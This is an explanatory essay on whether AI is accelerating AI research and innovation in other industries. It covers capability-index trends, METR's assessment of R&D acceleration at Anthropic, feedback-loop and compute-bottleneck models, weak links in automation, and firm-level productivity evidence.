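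| 3-fold | 15-fold | 59% |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 41% |

Suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points. Steady exponential growth in effective compute then produces a straight line. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and training compute stops growing, progress continues at 59 percent of its previous rate, or about 8 of the 14 points a year. But efficiency gains would probably slow too unless laboratories kept adding staff and compute for experiments. We would therefore expect input-driven growth to produce a straight line on the ECI, though compounding could also produce one.

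### Efficiency gains that come from scale

Some of the measured gain in efficiency may come from using more compute. In the MIT FutureTech study mentioned earlier, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small modern transformers and small LSTMs, an older kind of network. According to Epoch AI's Gradient Updates, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in training runs of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large. Extrapolating to 10²³ calculations, roughly the frontier in the study's data, gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold.

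Most of that advantage came from the switch to the transformer and from Chinchilla rebalancing, a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from.

The two measurements imply that the transformer's advantage grows roughly as compute to the power 0.42. Five times as much compute would almost double the advantage, even if nobody invented anything new. Someone comparing old and new models would record this as algorithmic progress, but the advantage would stop growing if training runs stopped growing.

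The study estimates the total gain at the frontier as 2.23-fold a year, well below the newsletter's best guess. Its largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ calculations, so the frontier figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The study didn't test improvements in data experimentally and left out post-training. Better data could explain much of the difference. Epoch AI's Gradient Updates describes better data as a more likely explanation than scale for the rise in capabilities over the year before the piece was written, when training compute grew little.

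These details affect whether fully automated research would accelerate, which depends on the ratio *p*/*b* from Jones's equation. Researchers estimate this ratio by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research effort. If research effort and efficiency both triple every year, the ratio is 1, which is the threshold for acceleration. With the same growth in effort, the ratio is 2.1 if efficiency grows tenfold and 0.73 if it grows 2.23-fold. Some of the growth in efficiency may come from larger training runs instead of research, which would make the true ratio lower. The newsletter's author came to think an explosion less likely after considering this evidence, but didn't rule it out.

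### Why progress sped up in 2024

Growth in training compute can't easily explain the change, because it was about fivefold a year both before and after. Before reasoning models, the ECI rose by 6 points a year. If efficiency was growing threefold a year then, and the relationship between effective compute and the ECI stayed the same, a rise of 14 points a year would require efficiency to grow about 110-fold a year. That is far above the newsletter's range, so some other input probably changed. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, laboratories began using more compute to run models, doing more reinforcement learning and training models to reason in writing.

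Part of the gain from reasoning was a one-time jump. Ho and Berg estimated that early reasoning models delivered roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some benchmarks. At the earlier rate, 15 times the effective compute added 6 points, so a tenfold gain should add about 5. In September 2024, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models, close to that prediction. But the gap had widened to 8.3 points by the end of February 2025, so a single jump doesn't explain the faster pace that followed.

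Laboratories may have kept up that pace by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which had previously used little of their compute. If reinforcement learning started at 1 percent of training compute and grew 50-fold a year while the total grew fivefold, its share would reach 10 percent after one year and 100 percent after two. From then on, it couldn't grow faster than the total. Progress should then slow unless laboratories find something else to expand. The ECI showed no clear sign of a slowdown by summer 2026.

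The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming tasks that a program can check, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. AI capability overall may have accelerated less than these measures. That would fit METR's results on judgement and the slower growth that Naam describes. The WeirdML results complicate this explanation, because a program can check those answers too. Reinforcement learning may have helped most under the conditions that laboratories trained for, such as using tools and making many attempts.

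A burst of compute explains jumps in individual models better than it explains the change in 2024. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd notes that it cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Anthropic could not repeat such an increase every two months. Outside estimates also put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index. Large investments also don't always produce a jump. ryan_greenblatt (2025) found in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress in 2025 was only somewhat faster than before, despite much more reinforcement learning and several training runs far larger than GPT-4's.

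If AI were speeding up AI research, that would support compounding, but models were too weak for this to explain faster progress in 2024. GPT-4o, one of the best models that spring, had a time horizon of about 6 minutes, meaning it failed about half of the tasks that take people that long. Such a model could hardly have doubled the pace of research. Todd thinks that even in early 2026, AI was probably speeding up overall progress only about 1.2-fold.

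Feedback could have become important since June 2026. According to Newsroom America, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. The steady ECI trend up to June doesn't rule out important feedback before then either, because growing help from AI may have offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

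## How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic sells coding models to other companies, and its own engineers use models from the same family to build the next ones. The product clearly helps improve the technology it is based on, whereas nobody has yet shown that developing robots improves cars. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR study from inside the company how strong this feedback loop is.

METR defines acceleration as the ratio of two growth rates, as 박 explains in *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026). If an index used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 30, the acceleration is 2. For a quantity that grows by a percentage, the ratio is between the logarithms of the yearly growth factors. A quantity that used to triple every year has to grow ninefold a year for an acceleration of 2, because it then grows as much in one year as it used to in two.

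METR also asks how fast progress would be today if Anthropic had no AI to help. In an invented example, a quantity used to double every year, now grows ninefold a year, and would grow threefold without AI. Growth is then about 3.2 times as fast as before, but only twice as fast as it would be without AI. Nobody can observe the growth rate without AI, so any figure for AI's share of an acceleration includes some guesswork.

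### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They had to request each item, and Anthropic refused a few requests it considered too sensitive. On October 22 they gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR published a redacted summary on November 5.

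The main measure here is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers models the company has not released. 박 reports that it rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95 percent interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
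| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most METR staff on the project | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

The overall judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure that progress on broader work has sped up as much.

The result depends heavily on where the trend is assumed to bend. In April 2026, Anthropic analysed its index and got an acceleration of 1.86 with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 with the bend at Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later. METR's data covers a longer period after the bend, so its estimate should be steadier.

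METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the improvement since then, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Unreleased models also help explain why Epoch AI's public index showed no acceleration up to June. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that, from public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule this out.

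METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the 80 percent applies to the extra 14 points a year, the index would rise by about 18 points a year without AI's help, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

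METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This finding matters more for compounding than the size of the current speed-up, but it is hard to evaluate because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

### How far to trust the assessment

METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that most informed its conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

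The assessment has other weaknesses. The best models already score close to the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes differences between new models increasingly hard to measure. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

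Anthropic's private estimates were close to METR's. Under its safety policy, the company crosses an early-warning threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the overall speed-up from AI below twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate only slightly under 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. From the private figures, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 for one leading indicator.

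METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic may have crossed the threshold by July 15, though it agrees that catastrophic risks from the models at that time were low. The agreement between Anthropic and METR only modestly supports the estimate, since both relied on Anthropic's data.

### What researchers gain from AI tools

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it should also have made researchers much more productive. Randomised trials are the best way to measure this, but it has been hard to run them fast enough to keep up with changes in AI tools. METR's first trial, using data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 percent slower.

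METR began a second trial that August with newer tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR considered the results unreliable by February 2026. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any tasks without AI. Suppose AI makes half of all developers twice as fast and does nothing for the rest. If the first half stay away, the trial will show no effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who applied. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long they had spent on each task.

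Surveys avoid these problems but depend on respondents' judgement. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked how much more value they created with AI. This can differ from how much faster they worked. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken days, but nobody would have built it without AI. Respondents reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

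Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In April 2026 they estimated a roughly fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, and by November some were informally reporting gains of about 12-fold from internal models, according to Cotra. These figures are probably too high. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited past research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

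Counts of code are more objective but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain because it measures quantity, not quality.

Suppose an engineer spends half of each day writing code, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast. The same work then takes 0.5 ÷ 8 + 0.5 = 0.56 of a day, so the engineer gets 1.8 times as much done. Even if coding took no time, output would only double, because the rest of the work would still take half a day.

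An eightfold rise in code means engineers have also changed what they do. METR (2026) describes two possibilities. Writing code may have become far faster, by a factor of at least 23 in one version of the model, while the additional code is worth little, or the speed-up may be smaller and the additional code worth more. If both the speed-up and the value of the additional code were large, engineers would have written more than eight times as much.

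AI is also getting better at deciding what to try. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for 2025 models. This matters because if a model only writes code, people still have to choose the experiments, and they become the bottleneck.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

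Even a true fourfold gain in productivity would speed up AI progress by much less than four times, because progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. Cotra estimates that if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments are equally important. In her simple formula, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute, so making labour four times as productive without adding compute only doubles algorithmic progress. The table applies her formula, assuming that algorithms originally supplied half of all progress.

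| Gain in labour productivity | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4-fold | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9-fold | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12-fold | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

These are only the initial effects, which fade as the easy ideas run out. Suppose research effort has to triple each year for algorithmic efficiency to keep tripling. Doubling that pace means two triplings a year, so both efficiency and effort have to grow ninefold. If staff and experiments still only triple effort, AI has to supply another tripling every year. This is why Cotra thinks the productivity gain needed to sustain a doubled pace is now about 10-fold, though she considers the figure very uncertain. METR likewise cares less about how high productivity already is than about whether it is growing faster.

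This is also a problem for an argument from Anthropic, reported by The Decoder. The company thinks progress could accelerate and compound even if Claude never develops good research judgement, because each engineer gets far more done when people handle only a few percent of the work. But if people still have to do 5 percent of the original work, output per engineer can rise at most 20-fold, and the growth rate would be higher only until engineers reached that limit.

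### Calculating the strength of the loop

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They multiplied three numbers, and if the result is above 1, the growth rate rises even if outside inputs don't grow.

The first number is the return to research, the ratio *p*/*b* from Jones's equation. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so this number is 1. The second is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. In Epoch AI's data, models trained with 1 percent more compute tend to score about 0.065 points higher on the ECI, and they assumed that better algorithms have the same effect. Because they measure capability as an exponential of the ECI, this gives an elasticity of 6.5.

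The third number is how much additional research effort each ECI point provides. There was almost no direct evidence on this, so they calculated how large it would have to be:

1 × 6.5 × additional effort per point > 1

The threshold is 1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.154, or about 15 percent. At that value, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises the ECI by 0.065 points, which increases research effort by 1 percent, just enough to produce the next 1 percent gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to reach the threshold it would have to make Anthropic's research effort about 15 percent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

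Cunningham and colleagues compared the threshold with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold even though the staff's estimate is probably too high.

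If the 12-fold gain that staff reported later also came from 16 points of progress, it would be about 15 percent per point. But the internal models are presumably more capable than Opus 4.8, which would spread the gain over more points and make it smaller per point. The 12-fold figure also describes gains in staff's own work, and labour is only part of research effort. In Cotra's formula, a 12-fold gain in labour raises total effort only 3.5-fold, or about 8 percent per point over the same 16 points.

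The threshold is at least as uncertain as the reported gains, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table shows the threshold for three estimates of algorithmic progress, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | 0.73 | +21% |
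| 3-fold | 1.0 | +15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | +7% |

Under the highest estimate, a benefit of 9 percent per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to rise, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

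### Why a doubled pace need not sustain itself

METR's assessment came out seven weeks after this calculation, and Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill worked on both. A doubled pace is compatible with the finding that the loop is too weak.

Suppose that growth in staff and compute would raise the index by 15 points a year without feedback, and that each point of progress improves AI research enough to produce another half point. The feedback adds 7.5 points, then 3.75, then 1.9 and so on, for a total of 30 points a year. A feedback loop with half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration can therefore eventually double the pace. If staff and compute stop growing, the loop no longer has the original 15 points a year to amplify, so progress slows.

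A loop of strength *s* below 1 eventually multiplies the pace by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). At 9 percent per ECI point, the strength is about 0.56 and the pace rises 2.3-fold. If labour makes up only half of research effort, the strength is 0.28 and the pace rises 1.4-fold. METR's estimate of 1.9 is between these figures, so it fits a loop that is strong but below the threshold of 1.

The formula also gives a reason for concern, because a loop below the threshold can still produce very rapid progress if outside inputs keep growing. Raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.75 would take the pace from twice its original level to four times, and a strength of 0.9 would take it to ten times.

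METR's finding is still evidence that the loop has become stronger, because the historical rate already included some help from AI and METR attributes most of the current acceleration to additional help. But one change in the growth rate isn't enough to tell whether progress has moved to a new steady pace or started an acceleration that will continue, since either could produce 29 points in the first year.

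### Research without people

AI systems have more trouble carrying out research on their own. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies on this. Trehan and Chopra (2026) examined four autonomous research attempts and found a range of weaknesses, both in judging what was worth pursuing and in carrying it out. Coming up with ideas may be less of a problem, since Si and colleagues (2025) found that AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with people's ideas.

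Such weaknesses are consistent with METR's finding, which concerns people and AI working together. An agent that can't choose a worthwhile experiment can still save a researcher weeks of programming. Cunningham and colleagues note a similar pattern in the system cards that AI companies publish with new models. Models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but seldom succeed at complex debugging.

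Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's apple-picking model (2026) describes one way this could limit the loop. Some improvements are like apples on low branches, which agents can pick quickly and cheaply. Spending more on agents brings less and less, because the remaining apples are too high for them. People work more slowly but can reach higher, so it makes sense for a laboratory to use agents first and people afterwards. Agents would then do a large share of the work and speed up progress for a while, but could not sustain that progress alone. A better AI model could reach higher branches, so the loop's strength depends on how many new improvements each generation can reach.

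### Compute as a bottleneck

The compute needed for experiments could also limit the loop. AI can make researchers' work much faster, but a test that needs 1,000 chips for a week still needs them. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute, which is high if one can easily replace the other. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour becomes more productive and experimental compute stays fixed, assuming both start out equally important.

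| Gain in labour productivity | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 (Cotra's formula) | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.6 times | 2 times | 2.3 times |
| 10-fold | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100-fold | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research effort. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the actual elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

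METR's finding makes very low elasticities less likely. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve at least 2.5 times as fast. If the elasticity is 0.5, faster researchers could not achieve this unless Anthropic also ran many more experiments. It may have done so, because METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. Coding agents also use chips, so a lab that gives them more computing power has less for experiments.

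Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With compute at 10, raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising quality further, to 1,000, adds nothing until compute grows as well. In this case, an automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips would soon stop making progress.

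They also suggest that past experience may exaggerate this problem. Compute has been growing quickly, so researchers have had little reason to look for algorithms that work well without more of it. If chips became scarce, researchers might find some.

### Testing Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra expects better AI to speed up researchers more and more, which would produce better AI sooner. She argues that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz also thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. He cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

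Each further doubling of the pace requires a much larger gain in labour. In the simplified version of Cotra's formula above, doubling the pace requires a 9-fold gain, quadrupling it a 49-fold gain, and increasing it eightfold a 225-fold gain. AI could plausibly supply these gains if nothing else changed. At 9 percent per point and 29 points a year, labour productivity would grow about 12-fold a year, so the second doubling would take around eight months and the third less than four.

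But this leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, it would account for about 7.5 of the 29 points a year, and better algorithms would account for the other 21.5. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points, so efficiency is growing about 27-fold a year. If the return to research is 1, research effort also has to grow 27-fold a year to maintain the current pace.

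Growth in staff and experiments increases research effort about threefold. If labour is half of research effort, AI's 12-fold gain multiplies that by another 3.5, for a total of about 10-fold. This is far too little to sustain the current pace of progress, so progress would slow down. If labour were all of research effort, the total would be about 37-fold, and progress would speed up a little more before levelling off. But with a return to research of 2.1, effort would have to grow only about fivefold a year, so even the 10-fold total would be enough for progress to accelerate further.

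Cotra's extrapolation therefore depends mainly on the return to research, which estimates of past algorithmic progress put anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.1. It also assumes that AI will keep helping researchers as much per point as staff say it has so far. Both assumptions could be true, and cautious forecasts have not had a good record. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold in 2026. But the public evidence shows only one change of pace, and Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress that could show whether it will continue.

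## Whether AI speeds up innovation in other industries

Even if AI is speeding up AI research, other industries may not innovate any faster. An AI laboratory can test a new training method in days, but a drug company has to wait to see whether patients recover. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities, which allows for this outcome. Innovation in other industries could also help AI, through better chip materials, cheaper electricity or money from customers.

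### General-purpose technologies

Economists call a technology general-purpose if many sectors use it, it leads to further inventions in those sectors, and it keeps improving rapidly. The electric motor is a standard example, since it changed factories, farms, shops and house building. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) argue in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* that AI, and deep learning in particular, may also be general-purpose.

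They build on a 1995 theory by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, in which improvements in the core technology and in its uses raise each other's value. Suppose a better AI model would save a hospital $1 million a year if the hospital's records are on paper and $5 million if they are digital. The better model gives hospitals a reason to digitise their records. Once many have, developers can charge more for the next model, so they have a reason to spend more on building it. Like the car and the robot in the earlier matrix, the model and the hospital have positive cross elasticities in both directions.

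AI developers and the industries that use AI will probably both invest too little. A hospital that digitises its records makes better models more profitable to develop, which helps every other hospital, but nobody pays it for that. Developers likewise receive only part of what their models are worth to customers. A company that makes both the model and the products captures more of these benefits, which is some reason for firms like Google and Tesla to do both. It still can't capture all of them, because no company will own every hospital, bank and farm that could use its models.

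### AI as a method of invention

Some inventions are useful mainly for making other inventions. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing, because breeders could use the same crossing technique to develop varieties for many regions. Optical lenses helped people directly as spectacles, and they also opened up new fields of science through microscopes and telescopes.

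Cockburn and colleagues expected deep learning to be a method of invention because so much research involves classifying things or predicting the result of an experiment. They expected much less of robotics, which they thought would mostly make existing production cheaper. The distinction is now less clear, because some laboratories use automated equipment to run experiments that AI designs.

A method of invention can raise the level of innovation without making it compound. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as a plant breeder crosses existing varieties. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly. A breeder with 100 varieties can make 4,950 different crosses, and one with 110 can make 5,995. In a later model by Charles Jones, a recipe can use any number of ingredients, so 100 ingredients allow about 10³⁰ recipes, which Jones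 treats as essentially infinite.

Weitzman concludes that the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth more than the capacity to think of them. Suppose a breeder with 100 varieties can test 100 crosses a year, and one in ten succeeds. The collection grows by ten varieties a year, however many untested crosses remain, so growth is 10 percent in the first year and 9 percent in the second. If an AI model picks better crosses and half of them succeed, the collection grows by 50 varieties a year, which is 50 percent in the first year, 33 percent in the second and 25 percent in the third. To keep the growth rate up, the breeder would need to test ever more crosses or keep getting better at choosing them.

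AI can help a lot with the processing that Weitzman had in mind. *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) describes Microsoft's search for a new battery electrolyte, the material that carries charge between a battery's two ends. AI models cut 32.6 million hypothetical materials to about 500,000. Adding physics simulations reduced these to about 150, and further AI filters and expert judgement left 18 for the laboratory. Researchers made and tested the best candidate less than nine months after the search began, instead of the usual several years. Nobody could have tested 32.6 million materials by hand, but people still had to make the electrolyte, and a tested material needs much more work before it can be sold in a battery.

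### How quickly researchers can check a result

AI can propose ideas in almost any field within minutes. How long it takes to find out whether they work varies much more.

| Field | How researchers check a result | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A program checks a formal proof | Minutes to hours |
| Algorithms | A computer runs the code and measures its speed | Seconds to hours |
| Weather forecasting | They compare the forecast with the weather | Days, or almost none with past records |
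| Alloys | They make and test a small batch | Weeks |
| Drugs | They run trials in patients | Years |

As in AI development, the longer each round of improvement takes, the fewer rounds fit in a year. If each round brings a 1 percent improvement, weekly rounds compound to 68 percent a year and four-weekly rounds to only 14 percent. AI has settled long-open problems in mathematics, where a wrong proof does little harm and a program can reject it immediately. Weather forecasters have nearly the same advantage because they can test a new model on decades of past weather before relying on it.

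Materials research is much slower. In Krause (2026), *New materials can cost 10 years and up to $100 million*, the chief executive of Radical AI, which runs an automated laboratory in New York, blames trial and error, a scientific literature too large for anyone to read, and instruments designed for manual use. His laboratory's AI reads papers, proposes an alloy, makes and tests it, and uses the result to choose the next one.

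Krause says the laboratory found 300 alloys in 16 weeks. Over 22 years, researchers worldwide had reported experiments on 3,493 compositions of the same general type, high-entropy alloys. The laboratory's pace was therefore about 975 a year, six times the whole field's 159. But Krause has a company to promote, and the number of alloys found is weak evidence of how useful they are. The ten years in his title also cover the whole process from the first idea to the factory floor. Faster discovery shortens only the early stages, and manufacturers still have to test whether a component made from the alloy survives years of heat and stress.

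New materials are one of the few routes by which another industry's inventions could directly improve AI. Krause notes that chips are reaching limits at the atomic scale and that better batteries, power grids and fusion reactors all depend on new materials. A material that makes chips more efficient would lower the cost of every later model. But if it takes ten years to reach a factory, a material discovered in 2026 would not help AI developers until 2036. Even if it took two years instead of ten, this loop would be much slower than one in which a laboratory's coding model helps build its successor a few months later.

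### Weak links

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, five for designing the molecule and five for trials. Even if AI made the design instant, the trials would still take five years, so development would be only twice as fast. Similarly, instant coding would only double the output of an engineer who spends half their time coding.

| Share of the original time that AI removes | Speed of the whole project |
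|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Most of the benefit of automation comes from automating the last parts of the work. Automating the first half only doubles the speed, while going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by ten. Economists call the parts that hold everything else back weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives computing as an example. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

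Weak links also explain why automating part of a job doesn't always reduce demand for the people who do it. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to their other tasks, which became more valuable as machines got better at reading scans.

The same reasoning applies to whole economies. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, notes that software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy, so even free and unlimited software would have a limited effect. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI that replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up about half of the economy's inputs, would raise output by 19 percent. The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions, but that gain is small compared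 with what many AI companies predict.

History gives the argument some support. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, while electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet came into use. These technologies may have kept growth from slowing, but none raised the long-run rate.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how much of past growth came from automation. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023. Growth came mainly from using machines for more tasks, because the tasks people still did soon limited the gains from better machines.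 This supports the case for reuse, since adapting a model to a task that no machine could do before may be worth more than improving it at a task it already does. The measurement is fragile, however, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

Jones and Tonetti's model of the future contains a compounding loop, in which automation leads to more ideas, which lead to further automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These dates are highly uncertain. Less than three weeks before Jones and Tonetti released this version of their paper, Coey (2026) quoted the same paper in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*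 as putting a detectable explosion some time after 2100.

The two camps disagree about whether AI can remove the weak links themselves. Those who expect AI and robots to run laboratories, design trials and build factories will expect the links to disappear one after another, in which case the model also predicts an explosion. But some links don't depend on ability, such as a heart drug trial that takes five years because researchers need to know what happens to patients after that long. Cunningham and colleagues add that politics and regulation could considerably slow the use of AI even if the technical conditions for acceleration exist.

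### What firms report

So far, few firms have noticed an effect from AI. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, most often to generate text. But 89 percent of executives said it had not changed their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent reported no effect on employment.

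The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or by 2.25 percent in American firms. The overall figure is less than half a percent a year, which would be welcome in economies where productivity has barely grown but is far from explosive growth. Executives know their own businesses well, but they may not know what AI will be able to do in 2028. They used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and the survey ended before the much stronger models of 2026 came out.

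Economists don't agree on the size of the effect either. Yotzov and colleagues cite one forecast that AI will raise American productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, and another that it will add 1.5 percentage points to productivity growth every year, which would total about 16 percent over the same period. The forecasts use different measures of productivity, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

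Productivity surveys can miss innovation, because a new product may take years to raise sales. Acharya and colleagues looked at patents instead. They used records of when 2,600 listed American companies installed AI products, and compared changes in each group of adopters with those in companies that had not yet adopted. After adoption, companies filed more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. The adopters' productivity rose by about 8.9 percent relative to non-adopters. Across the economy, this would add about 0.61 percent to productivity in a typical year after adoption.

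This is better evidence that AI can help firms invent, but the patents date from 2011 to 2021, before ChatGPT. Adopters also spent more on research and hired more inventors, so some of the extra patents came from extra money and staff, though Acharya and colleagues also find more patents per inventor. The 8.9 percent rise is a change in level, so we can't tell from it whether adopters kept growing faster.

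The researchers also found that AI helped focused firms more than diversified ones. They had expected the opposite, because diversified firms have more varied information to process. They suggest that a firm in one line of business collects more consistent data, knows its field better and has fewer departments to coordinate. The firms studied used AI rather than built it, but a company that counts on reuse, such as a carmaker that also makes robots, could have similar problems.

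### Why gains may lag

Those who expect large effects reply that new technologies often lower measured productivity before they raise it. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve because it looks like a J on a chart. Suppose 100 employees make 100 units a year. The firm takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign its procedures around AI, and output falls to 90. The next year, all 100 work in production again, and output rises to 120. Measured productivity falls 10 percent in the first year because the statistics exclude the new procedures from the firm's output.

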